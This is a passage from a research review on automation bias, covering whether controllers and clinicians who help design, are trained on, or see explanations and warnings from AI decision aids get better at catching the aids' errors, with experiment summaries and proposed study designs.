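Designers of such an aid therefore have to weigh how readily controllers will accept its advice against how independent that advice is of their own judgment. Matching a controller's style may be worthwhile if she would otherwise ignore a sound conflict detector. But if the aid is supposed to provide a second opinion, it needs to give a different answer when hers is wrong.

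### Pilots and controllers who help with design

Aviation experts, including the FAA in 2003, have long recommended involving users in design. In its report on the fire trials, Aviation Today suggested giving aircrews a greater role in future developments.

The interviews in *Understanding the Human Factors Limitations of Automated Conflict Resolution* are an example of such involvement. Researchers asked air traffic controllers in Southern California about their current work and possible future work with automated conflict resolution. The researchers wanted to learn what unwritten knowledge controllers use in hazardous weather, when workload is especially high, and when a mathematically optimal solution would be poor in practice.

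Consulting the controllers in this way could well lead to a better algorithm. It might also make them more alert to the algorithm's weaknesses, since they had to think of situations in which it would go wrong. But they were describing future technology, so the interviews could not show whether they became better at catching its errors.

Pilots also shape automation informally once it is in use. In a 1998 survey by Australia's Bureau of Air Safety Investigation, many pilots gave examples of entering incorrect or fictitious data to make a system do what they wanted. Wood reports that they mostly did this to comply with difficult air traffic control instructions or to make up for shortcomings in the software during descent. A pilot who does this has learned something specific about the system's limits, but the system is now working from false data, which could make its later behaviour harder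 to predict. The survey did not test whether such pilots were better or worse at noticing failures.

Even professional designers may not know enough about how a system and its users will behave together. An FAA-led team warned in 1996 that designers, pilots, operators, regulators and researchers all lacked sufficient knowledge and skills. It also pointed to possible mismatches between how manufacturers expected crews to use automation and how crews actually used it. A pilot who joins a design team could help correct those expectations, but she could also pick up the team's mistaken assumptions, which would make her less likely to notice when the system departs from them.

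### An experiment that could answer the question

The aviation studies measured error detection without varying participation, and the work with controllers did not measure participation in the ordinary sense or the acceptance of wrong advice. An experiment on how participation affects error detection would need three groups of controllers using the same finished aid. One group would have spent some weeks helping to develop it, another would have spent the same time practising with it, including on cases where it fails, and the third would have received ordinary training. Assigning controllers at random would prevent the keenest or most knowledgeable from all ending up in the development group.

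The test should resemble a normal shift. Controllers would need other work to do, and the aid would have to perform steadily for well over 20 minutes, because monitoring got worse at that point in the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues. The researchers would then introduce both wrong recommendations and conflicts that the aid fails to flag, since the type of error could matter. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026) examined how an aid's tendency towards certain errors affects trust and reliance in a simulated drone task.

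Researchers should also record which information controllers look at before accepting a recommendation, which would show how often they check. Afterwards, controllers could judge a separate set of recommendations with no other work to do, which would show how well they recognise errors when they do check.

Such an experiment would need more participants than most studies of professionals. In Skitka's second experiment, the number of wrong instructions people followed, out of six, had a standard deviation of 1.88. If controllers varied as much, and participation reduced the average by 1.2 (20 percentage points), researchers would need about 39 controllers per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Three groups would require almost 120 controllers, compared with the 16 in Westin's simulations. Giving each controller more errors to catch would make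 the measurements more precise, but too many would make the aid obviously unreliable and change how closely controllers watched it.

If the controllers who helped with development caught more errors than those who had practised on failures, participation would have taught them something that training does not. If these two groups did equally well and better than the third, practice on failures would be the simpler way to get the same benefit. If the controllers who helped with development were best at recognising errors in the quiet test but no better during the shift, they would be failing to use what they knew when it was needed.

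## Do clinicians catch the errors of tools they helped design or were trained to use?

Clinicians seem better placed than most people to catch a decision aid's errors. They know the subject, they can examine the patient, and hospitals often train them to use new tools or ask them to help design them. Researchers have tested the effects of expertise and training by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice, but they know much less about the effects of helping with design, because studies of tools built with clinicians have mostly measured adoption, opinions and patients' outcomes.

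### How often wrong advice misleads future doctors

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues asked 120 Australian students in the last two years of medical school to prescribe drugs for nine imaginary patients. Each patient's list contained one drug that was unsafe for that patient, and in most cases the possible harm was serious. For three patients, the software gave no support. For another three, it warned only about the unsafe drug. For the remaining three, it failed to warn about the unsafe drug and falsely warned about a safe one. Students could look up any drug in a standard reference within the software, and the researchers told them to follow the reference if it conflicted with a warning.

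| | No support | Correct support | Wrong support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe drug missed | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Safe drug withheld | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Students missed nearly half of the unsafe drugs even without support, so the lack of a warning accounts for only about 29 of the 78 percentage points in the last column. False warnings increased errors more, raising the share of safe drugs withheld by 57 points.

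If we treat each warning as advice not to prescribe, the students followed about 92% of correct warnings and 64% of false ones. This gives a d′ of about 1.0 and a c of about −0.9, close to the figures for the students in Skitka's flight simulator. Students who overrode false warnings often mentioned that the drug reference listed no such problem, which suggests that checking the reference helped them catch the errors.

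The software could still be worth having. If the error rates in the table stayed the same no matter how often the software failed, students would miss more unsafe drugs with it than without it only if it missed more than about 59% of them. This calculation leaves out the harm from false warnings.

Lyell and colleagues also told the students that they were evaluating software still in development, that its alerts had occasionally been wrong, and that they should always double-check. The students therefore had reason to see themselves as testers, yet they followed most of the false warnings. Students who believed the software was finished might have done even worse, but being asked to test the tool did not make these students reliable at catching its errors. They got no feedback during the test and had no influence on the software, so they had little chance to learn where it failed.

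### How much experience protects

Medical students may know too little to disagree with a warning. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms. For each one, the radiologists saw a rating that supposedly came from an AI system, then gave their own rating on BI-RADS, the standard scale for findings in breast images. The first ten suggested ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

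| Radiologists' experience | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists at all three experience levels did about equally well when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists did about twice as well as the others but still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. They averaged more than 15 years of practice, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Moderately experienced radiologists did about as well as the least experienced.

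A radiologist could also reject a wrong suggestion and choose a different wrong rating, so the table gives only upper limits for overreliance of about 80%, 75% and 55%. Another limitation, which Diagnostic Imaging reported, is that the radiologists never rated mammograms without the system. Some of the 12 may have been so hard that the radiologists would have rated them wrongly anyway.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compared how nine readers with different levels of experience assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel). Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as normal without the AI, but only 23% with it. The figure fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced ones. Each group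 provided only 30 readings in each condition, so the study may have missed a small effect on the very experienced readers.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, also found that more training strongly protected against wrong AI estimates (odds ratio 0.09). But the trainees read written descriptions instead of images, and the odds ratio needs confirmation in a larger group.

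These experiments concern what an AI system wrongly reports, but radiologists also have to find cancers that it misses. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment in which the share of cancers that readers detected fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed them. The readers also looked less at those mammograms, which fits the attention-based explanation of complacency from aviation.

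Experience therefore helps, at least when an expert can recognise the aid's suggestion as wrong. But working on an aid is supposed to teach a radiologist things about it that she would not learn from years of reading mammograms. An expert who has seen the aid fail might be better able to catch its errors than an equally experienced colleague who has not.

### Doctors trained to question AI

Training is a more direct way to teach clinicians about an aid's weaknesses. It may be especially important when the aid is a language model, which writes fluently whether or not it is right. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, says it is plausible that this fluency makes automation bias more likely, but that the idea is untested.

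*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan from the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, and the other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Consulting them was optional, but NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants did.

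Reviewers scored the doctors' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors with unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' preferred diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones.

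These averages cover all six cases, but three contained no errors. If both groups did equally well on those three, the doctors given flawed recommendations chose the right diagnosis in only about 62% of the cases where the recommendation was wrong.

Since every doctor had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether it helped. Untrained doctors might have done just as badly or much worse. The course covered language models in general, so the doctors had no particular reason to expect mistakes in these three cases. But someone who had spent months testing a diagnostic tool might know, for example, that it tends to overlook drug side effects.

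*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial in which 72 AI-trained doctors received recommendations from a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Both groups received the errors, so the trial did not repeat the earlier comparison between right and wrong advice. One group also saw estimates of how accurate the recommendations were and scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The course had therefore left these doctors with considerable room for improvement, since changing what appeared on the screen was enough to raise their scores.

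Training may do more to help doctors benefit from good advice than to help them catch bad advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites evidence that language models may be more helpful to doctors who have had AI training. If so, doctors' diagnoses could improve after a course even if the doctors became no better at rejecting the model's mistakes.

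### What clinicians change when they help design a tool

In *Designing AI for Trust and Collaboration in Time-Constrained Medical Decisions*, Jacobs, He and colleagues (2021) worked with primary care clinicians on a tool for choosing antidepressants. Ten clinicians commented on an early version in 30-minute sessions. The researchers then redesigned the tool, and eight clinicians tried the new version on an invented patient. Four of the eight had taken part before.

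The clinicians' comments led to substantial changes. They wanted to discuss treatments with their patients, so the new version let them edit the symptoms behind a recommendation and see each drug's side effects. They asked what to do about a patient who was likely to stop treatment, so the researchers added suggestions such as an earlier follow-up visit. Some also showed the kind of foresight that supporters of the learning view hope for. They worried that if a score predicted a patient would stay on the same drug, that patient might get less attention and suffer side effects at home.

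The clinicians also wanted to decide once whether to trust the tool, preferably based on clinical trials, because they had too little time per patient to reconsider with every recommendation. The researchers therefore replaced the explanation of each prediction with a link to information about how they had validated the model. This may well suit a 20-minute appointment, but deciding only once could make errors harder to catch, because a clinician may go on to accept the tool's advice for the patients it handles badly. Jacobs and colleagues recognise this problem and argue that developers then have to work out in advance when the tool is likely to be wrong.

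When the new version gave surprising advice, clinicians often became confused and abandoned it. One clinician who had attended the earlier sessions was puzzled when the model predicted that a seemingly healthy middle-aged patient had a high risk of stopping treatment. The half hour of consultation had evidently not taught this clinician what to expect from the model.

Rejecting surprising advice is a reasonable habit if the tool's errors look strange, but it also leads clinicians to reject good advice that differs from usual practice. It doesn't protect them against a wrong recommendation for a familiar drug either. Jacobs and colleagues collected opinions and did not test whether clinicians accepted wrong advice, so their study can't show whether the habit helps more than it harms.

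### What hospitals measured afterwards

Duke University Hospital put Sepsis Watch, a tool that clinicians had helped to design, into daily use. Every hour, it estimates how likely a patient is to develop sepsis within the next four hours. According to *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, clinicians, administrators and data scientists designed the procedure for acting on these predictions while the model was still in development. That procedure can matter as much to patients as the predictions themselves.

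Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020) described the program's introduction in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*. The review *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* reports that during a six-month pilot, the system was available 99.3% of the time and, on an average day, identified 14 patients who met the criteria for sepsis and seven at high risk. The review also says that care improved, but the figures it gives, such as 62% of patients receiving antibiotics within three hours, are from before the system's introduction and provide only a baseline. The pilot figures do not show how often staff acted on a false alert or overlooked a patient because no alert appeared.

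Adams and colleagues (2022), cited in *Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025), followed patients' outcomes at several hospitals after the introduction of TREWS, another sepsis warning system. Outcomes are a poor guide to overreliance, though they matter more to patients than whether staff agreed with an alert. If staff treated everyone the system flagged, patients with sepsis could do better because they got antibiotics sooner, while patients without it received drugs they did not need. Better outcomes among the patients with sepsis would not show that anyone had recognised a false alert.

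Evaluations of other prediction models have similar gaps. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* lists deaths, time to treatment and adherence to alerts among the outcomes researchers measured. Adherence usually combines right and wrong alerts, so it doesn't show whether clinicians rely on the tool only when it is right. Suppose a system gives 100 alerts, half of them false. One doctor acts on 45 true alerts and 15 false ones, and another acts on 30 of each. Both have an adherence of 60%, but only the first can tell true alerts from false ones.

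A hospital or clinic could learn a lot from data it may already have. One example is a Dutch tool for treating urinary tract infections. Several general practitioners helped design its interface through user tests and expert groups. When a user entered a patient's details, the tool showed how similar patients had fared on different treatments. *Usability and Usefulness of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support Software* (Herter, Khuc and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of its users after a four-month trial in 2018. Of the 67 people who responded, 67% trusted the output and 73% found it understandable how the algorithm reached its predictions. Another paper on the trial linked the tool to more successful treatment.

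The survey measured trust, not whether anyone followed a bad prediction. However, the software recorded the drug each user had in mind before seeing the predictions and the one they chose afterwards. If researchers also had an independent judgement of the best treatment for each patient, they could use these records to count how often the tool led people to a worse choice.

The Dutch trial also shows that a tool "designed with clinicians" may be used mostly by people who had no part in designing it. Only a few general practitioners had helped with the design, but 263 people had access to the tool. Most of those who used it were practice assistants, and Herter and colleagues conclude that the developers should have involved assistants more. If helping with the design made those few general practitioners better at judging the tool, most users would still have missed that benefit. Researchers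 would have to compare the general practitioners who helped with their colleagues to find out whether it did.

### Arrangements that do not depend on the clinician's vigilance

If expertise and training protect clinicians only partly, changing when they see the AI's advice might help more. *Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) compared several arrangements in four studies of clinicians reading knee scans, electrocardiograms, spinal X-rays or endoscopy videos. In the usual arrangement, clinicians saw the advice together with the case. In another, they had to answer first and could change their answer after seeing the advice.

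In the least interactive arrangement, no clinician saw the AI's advice. The first clinician's answer stood if the AI agreed with it. Otherwise, a second clinician judged the case without knowing about the disagreement, and that second answer became final. Cabitza and colleagues only simulated this arrangement, using answers that clinicians had given before seeing any advice.

| Share of correct answers | Knee scans | ECGs | X-rays | Endoscopy |
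|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 76% | 54% | 79% | 77% |
| AI alone | 80% | 70% | 78% | 82% |
| Advice shown with the case | 84% | 82% | not tested | not tested |
| Clinician answers first, then sees advice | 77% | 66% | 88% | 80% |
| AI calls in a second clinician | 87% | 63% | 89% | 85% |

Calling in a second clinician, the least interactive arrangement, gave the best result in three of the four studies, although its lead on X-rays was too small to be reliable. Only the knee-scan study showed it beating the usual arrangement, because the other two did not test the usual arrangement. Making clinicians answer before seeing the advice did worse than the usual arrangement in both studies that compared them, so separating people from the advice does not always improve results.

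A short calculation shows when a second clinician helps. As before, U is the person's accuracy alone, A the AI's accuracy, and D the share of cases on which they disagree. If there are two possible answers and everyone's errors are independent, then

share of correct final answers = UA + UD

The first term covers cases where the clinician and the AI are both right, and the second covers disagreements that the second clinician settles correctly. The formula gives 87% for the knee scans, the same as the simulation. Whenever the AI does better than chance, this arrangement beats a single clinician. It beats the AI alone only if

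A < U² / [U² + (1 − U)²]

Letting two clinicians who are each right 76% of the time outvote an AI improves on the AI alone if the AI is right less than about 91% of the time. For the clinicians reading the ECGs, who were right only 54% of the time, that limit is about 58%. The AI was right on 70% of the ECGs, so letting two of these readers outvote it made the results worse.

Clinicians' errors are not always independent of the AI's. For endoscopy, Cabitza and colleagues' formula predicted 89% correct, but the simulation gave 85%, as we would expect if clinicians and the AI tended to find the same cases difficult. A second reader also takes time. For the knee scans, the first clinician and the AI disagreed on 32% of cases, so a hospital would need about a third more readings.

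These studies measured overall accuracy and did not involve clinicians in developing the AI, but they suggest that clinicians' influence might be most valuable in deciding who sees the advice and when. A radiologist who helps make that decision can reduce the effect of wrong advice on all her colleagues, including those who know nothing about how the AI works. But clinicians who want a quick answer in a short appointment, like those in Jacobs's study, may not choose the arrangement that catches the most errors.

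### Is reliance too narrow a measure?

Sivaraman and colleagues argue that research on clinical tools pays too much attention to trust, reliance, acceptance and accuracy on the AI's own task. Clinicians often do more than accept or reject a recommendation. They may follow part of it, or use an explanation to discuss treatment with a patient. A tool's role also changes between the laboratory and the hospital. For example, a prediction that impresses doctors in an experiment is useless in the hospital if it appears after they have ordered the treatment.

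Their most serious objection is that a wrong recommendation may do less harm than experiments suggest. A doctor who believes a mistaken diagnosis might order a test or schedule an early follow-up, which could reveal the mistake or even improve the patient's care. An experiment that ends with the diagnosis would still count the case as a failure.

That is a good reason to follow decisions for longer, but errors of reliance still matter. When Lyell's students accepted a false warning, the patient went without a necessary drug, and there was no later step to correct the mistake. Where there is a later step, researchers can include it and count how often it corrects the error. They can also score partial reliance by asking clinicians to write their own diagnosis, as Sivaraman and colleagues recommend, and checking which of the AI's mistakes appear in it.

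A tool's other benefits also can't show whether its users would notice a failure. An assistant that saves a doctor an hour a day may still lead her to miss a cancer. Sivaraman and colleagues want researchers to keep measuring reliance but make the measures more realistic, and to involve clinicians throughout development. Both would help show whether that involvement improves error detection.

### What would settle the matter

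To test whether training helps, researchers could randomly assign half of a group of doctors to take a course, then give some wrong recommendations to half of the trained doctors and half of the untrained ones. Training would have helped if wrong advice worsened the trained doctors' decisions less than the untrained doctors' decisions, and correct advice improved both groups' decisions equally.

Testing the effect of design work requires comparing clinicians with similar experience, because Dratsch's results show that experience alone can make a large difference. A hospital could recruit more volunteers than its design team needs and choose the team at random. Once the tool was finished, all the volunteers would use it on past cases with known diagnoses, so researchers could add errors to its advice, both false findings and missed ones, without putting patients at risk. Some errors should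 look like ordinary good advice, since clinicians may reject strange recommendations whether or not they know the tool. The volunteers would also need to judge comparable cases without the tool, to show which mistakes the advice had caused.

Such an experiment would need about 23 clinicians per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point difference in accuracy at the 5% significance level. This assumes that accuracy varies as much as it did within Dratsch's experience groups, where radiologists' accuracy on the 12 wrong suggestions had a standard deviation of roughly 12 percentage points. Few design teams include 23 clinicians from one specialty, so several hospitals would probably have to develop the tool together.

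## Do explanations and warnings help users reject wrong advice?

Few users have time to help develop a decision aid, but everyone who uses it can see an explanation of its advice. Users in co-design projects often ask for explanations. If a program shows a doctor why it predicts a heart attack, she might learn some of what the design team learned, including when to doubt the prediction, but the explanation may just give her a reason to agree with the prediction even if it is wrong.

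### What an explanation gives the user to check

Suppose a program predicts that a patient will soon have a heart attack. *Feature highlights* mark the facts that influenced the prediction most, such as two earlier diagnoses of heart disease. *Examples* show past patients with similar records. *Written reasons* give an argument in sentences, and a *confidence score* gives the estimated chance that the prediction is right.

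Highlighted inputs can show a doctor that the program relied on a diagnosis she knows is wrong. Examples can show that the supposedly similar patients were 20 years older than hers, and written reasons may contain a false statement. A confidence score gives her nothing to compare with the patient, though a low one might make her look more closely. None of these guarantees that she will notice an error, because a program can use sensible facts and still be wrong.

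The optimistic view is that explanations expose errors, so users should get better at telling right advice from wrong (a higher d′). The competing view is that users see the program can give reasons, conclude that it knows what it is doing, and accept more of its advice, whether right or wrong (a lower c).

Users who read an explanation carefully may still accept wrong advice. According to *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* (2026), an explanation condenses a case into a few pieces of information and can lead people to look for evidence that fits the model's answer. For example, a doctor who studies two highlighted diagnoses may not read the normal test result further down the page.

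### Mixed results from earlier experiments

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of earlier experiments as very mixed. It reports that explanations improved performance in some, made no difference in others and increased overreliance in a third group, which includes a 2021 experiment by Jacobs and colleagues on antidepressant choice. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) lists a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, on biased models and image explanations, among those where explanations failed to reduce overreliance or made it worse. It also cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which explanations had no significant effect on how well people and AI performed together.

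If an AI is much more accurate than its users, explanations can improve users' decisions just by making them agree with the AI more often. Bansal and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by using tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, such as judging the sentiment of a text. Explanations did not improve performance beyond what the AI's answers achieved alone. With explanations, people relied more on the AI whether it was right or wrong, even if a human had written the explanations. This fits the idea that people take explanations as a sign that the AI is competent.

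The experiments are hard to combine, partly because their designs differ. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Trust is the Same* that some show the AI's suggestion immediately while others ask for the user's own answer first, and that they measure trust in different ways. It is also possible that explanations help only under certain conditions.

### When checking is worth the effort

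Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people decide whether to check an AI's answer by weighing the effort against the benefit. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task, so people had little reason to use it. Reading an AI's argument about a passage, for example, may take as long as reading the passage.

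In five studies, 731 people had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw its route as a coloured line, and whenever the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall.

In the first study, the line made no detectable difference on small mazes, which people could easily solve themselves. On the largest mazes, people who saw the line accepted fewer wrong answers (a difference of 1.74 on the statistical model's scale, 95% credible interval 0.89 to 2.76). The line may also have helped on medium-sized mazes, where the estimated difference was 0.92 (95% credible interval −0.31 to 2.08).

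The second study replaced the line with written directions ("left, up, right"), which people had to trace through the maze. They accepted more wrong answers with the directions than with the line, and about as many as people who saw no explanation. If simply having an explanation made the AI seem competent, people should have accepted more wrong answers with the directions than with no explanation. But a list of turns is not very persuasive, and Vasconcelos and colleagues had deliberately removed features that might affect trust, so explanations could still have this effect in other settings.

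A worked example shows why the line helped and the directions did not. Suppose someone earns 50 cents for each correct answer, the higher of the two bonuses in the fourth study, and values her time at 20 cents a minute, roughly what the researchers paid. She needs 75 seconds to solve a large maze and always gets it right. Checking a line takes her 9 seconds, and checking written directions takes 60. If she finds that the route is wrong, she solves the maze herself. These times are invented.

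| What she does | Average time per maze | Correct answers | Bonus minus the value of her time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the AI's answer | 0 seconds | 80% | 40 cents |
| Solves the maze herself | 75 seconds | 100% | 25 cents |
| Checks the line | 24 seconds | 100% | 42 cents |
| Checks written directions | 75 seconds | 100% | 25 cents |

Without an explanation, or with only written directions, a user does best by accepting every answer, including the wrong ones. With the line, checking is slightly more worthwhile than accepting. On a small maze that she can solve in 6 seconds, she would earn 48 cents by solving it herself, so she doesn't need the line.

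The same arithmetic shows what knowing the AI's weaknesses could add. Suppose the AI is wrong on half of the mazes in one recognisable third and on only 5% of the rest, so it is still right 80% of the time. Someone who learned this by testing the AI during development could check the line on the risky mazes and accept the other answers. She would catch five out of six errors, spend about 16 seconds per maze and end up with about 43 cents. So knowing where an aid fails can help even when there is a good explanation, as long as an update doesn't change where it fails.

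Vasconcelos and colleagues also found that raising the bonus from 1 cent to 50 cents reduced overreliance. However, PsyPost's *Is AI making us stupid through cognitive offloading* describes experiments in which many participants kept accepting faulty AI answers even when researchers paid them for correct ones.

A more serious limitation is that the mazes made errors unusually easy to see. In the third study, the part of the line beyond a wall turned blue, and the 15 people who saw this version accepted no wrong answers. Highlighting a diagnosis doesn't expose an error in the same way, because the program may have used that diagnosis exactly as intended and still have predicted the wrong outcome.

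### Highlights that both help and harm

*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) tested highlights on a task with no such obvious sign of error. In the study, 200 participants judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. They gave their own answer, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. About half also saw how much each feature of the car had influenced the recommendation. The AI was 98% accurate on ordinary data, so the researchers altered some of its inputs to make it wrong half the time.

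On average, people gave up a right answer for a wrong recommendation 1.0 times in 12, and a wrong answer for a right recommendation 0.6 times, so the advice left them with about 0.4 fewer correct decisions each. This loss is unsurprising because the AI was no more accurate than a coin toss, but it also means there were plenty of errors that a useful explanation could have helped people notice.

In this study, people who saw explanations found the AI's reasoning clearer, and people who found the reasoning clearer adopted more of the AI's mistakes overall (a coefficient of +0.173). Clearer reasoning was directly associated with adopting fewer mistakes (−0.255). But people who found the reasoning clearer also thought the AI more competent and held it more responsible for the result, and both of these views were associated with adopting more mistakes (+0.428 combined).

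This pattern suggests that both accounts of explanations may be right. However, although Matschak and colleagues assigned the explanations at random, they could not assign how clear, competent or responsible people thought the AI was. People who generally trust AI may both rate its reasoning as clear and adopt its mistakes. In the randomised comparison, the reported correlation (0.105) implies that people with explanations adopted about 0.3 more mistakes on average, but this difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.14).

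### Scores and the timing of advice

A score shows users how strongly the AI favours an answer, but gives them no new evidence to check. Kokje and colleagues had 77 people judge whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. An AI that was right 92.5% of the time gave its answer for every pair. For half of the pairs, people also saw the AI's score for how similar the two faces were, and for the rest they could press a key to see it.

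People asked for the score on 12% of the pairs the AI got right and 20% of those it got wrong, so they had some sense of when to be suspicious. They were less likely to follow the AI when they asked, which made them significantly worse on pairs it got right. They improved on pairs it got wrong, but by too little to be reliable. They probably asked because they already had doubts, and the score did little to resolve them. Similarity scores had not reduced overreliance in three earlier studies of face matching either.

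A score could still help if it were reliably low when the advice was wrong, because users would then know when to check. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, AI-trained doctors reasoned better when they saw estimates of how accurate the recommendations were. A doctor can respond to a low estimate by checking the evidence for a diagnosis, but someone who has already compared two faces can do little except look again.

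In another experiment, Kokje and colleagues varied when 86 people saw the advice. Participants either saw the AI's answer immediately or answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs. When people answered first and a wrong AI answer contradicted them, they adopted it 16% of the time. But they had already made the same mistake as the AI on about a quarter of the pairs it got wrong, and nothing prompted them to reconsider those. Overall, their final answers matched 38% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 28% when people saw the advice immediately. Yet those who answered first were right on 93.2% of all pairs, slightly more often than the AI alone, because they made better use of its right answers.

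Other designs try to make people think before they can agree with the AI. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an experiment with several such measures, one of which made people wait before seeing the AI's explanation. The measures reduced reliance on wrong advice, but also on right advice, and people performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least. In co-design, users who choose the features they like may therefore reject the ones that would help them most. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) discusses showing people the explanation without the recommendation, so that they have to work out the answer themselves.

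### Reasons written by language models

Language models can write a fluent explanation for almost any answer, so it especially matters how hard an explanation is to check. A doctor can look up a dosage limit cited in support of a drug recommendation, but if the explanation is that the patient's symptoms fit one disease better than another, she may have to repeat the whole diagnosis to find the flaw. She could also learn something false from a wrong explanation and apply it to the next patient. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues note in *Don't Be Fooled* that few researchers have examined the harm that incorrect explanations can do.

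The experiments PsyPost describes suggest that conversational software encourages people to accept answers uncritically. People who enjoy effortful thinking or are good at solving unfamiliar problems rejected more wrong answers, while time pressure made uncritical acceptance more likely. These findings concern AI answers in general. To test whether the written reasons cause uncritical acceptance, researchers would have to give people the same wrong answers with and without those reasons.

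### Telling people that the AI makes mistakes

Warnings are easier to provide than explanations and don't depend on the quality of the AI's reasons. Vicente and Matute tested them in three experiments in which participants diagnosed an invented disease from tissue samples. Each sample contained dark and light cells, and the more common colour determined the diagnosis. Participants practised with feedback until they could do this reliably, then classified 60 samples with a simulated AI's recommendation and 25 more without it.

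The AI misclassified ten of the 60 samples, all of the same kind. In the first experiment, for example, it got every sample with 40% dark cells wrong and the others right. Because there were only two possible diagnoses, any participant who misdiagnosed one of those samples gave the same answer as the AI.

| | Errors with the AI, on samples it got wrong | Errors on the same kind of sample afterwards, without the AI |
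|---|---|---|
| **First experiment (175 students)** | | |
| Told that 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| Told that 80% are correct | 20% | 13% |
| Told nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| **Second experiment (198 people online)** | | |
| General warning about errors and bias | 17% | 14% |
| No warning | 30% | 28% |
| **Third experiment (243 people online)** | | |
| General warning | 32% | 15% |
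| No warning | 35% | 24% |
| General warning, but never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

In the second experiment, a warning of a few sentences nearly halved the number of wrong recommendations that people followed. It did not make them reject more of the right ones, since both groups made about 6% errors on equally difficult samples where the AI was right. The warning therefore made people better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones (d′ rose from about 2.1 to 2.5). It seems to have reminded them to use an ability they already had.

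But in the third experiment, the same warning made almost no difference while the AI was on. Once the AI was off, unwarned participants did significantly worse than people who had never used it, while warned participants did about as well as those people. This suggests the warning gave some protection, but the difference between the warned and unwarned groups was not itself significant. The evidence that describing accuracy as an error rate helps is also weak, because people told "20% wrong" did not differ reliably from those told "80% correct". Vicente and Matute mention an experiment by Vered and colleagues in which people learned about an AI's limitations and possible sources of error but still followed its wrong advice.

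Knowing roughly how often the AI was wrong did not stop people from following its wrong advice. In the first experiment, students who were told nothing estimated its error rate at 22%, closer to the true 17% than the other two groups' estimates, yet they followed the most wrong advice. Nobody told participants which samples the AI got wrong. Someone who had helped test it might have known, and could then have rejected all ten mistakes without doubting the other 50 recommendations. A warning about where the AI fails would be a much better test of whether explanations and warnings can replace the knowledge users might gain by helping to develop the AI.

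After the AI was turned off in Vicente and Matute's experiments, some participants kept making its error, apparently because they had learned it. This raises a further concern about involving users in development, since a radiologist who spends months working with an early version of an aid might likewise come to share its mistakes and become less able to notice them. However, the experiments lasted about 15 minutes, and the participants had no expertise in the task.

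Seeing errors can also leave people too distrustful. In TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, participants trusted an AI less as its advice got worse, and their trust did not fully recover when the advice improved. Similarly, people who test a poor prototype may keep doubting the finished aid after developers fix the errors.

### Explanations designed with users

*Co-design of Human-centered, Explainable AI for Clinical Decision Support* (Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues, 2023) describes explanations developed in Pisa for a system that predicts patients' future diagnoses from their medical history. The researchers designed the explanation method without users, built a first screen to display the explanations, and tested it with 41 health workers, mostly nurses and doctors.

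Each participant estimated two patients' chances of having a heart attack soon, before and after seeing the system's prediction that it would happen. For one patient, the system also showed which past diagnoses had led to the prediction. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the system's answer:

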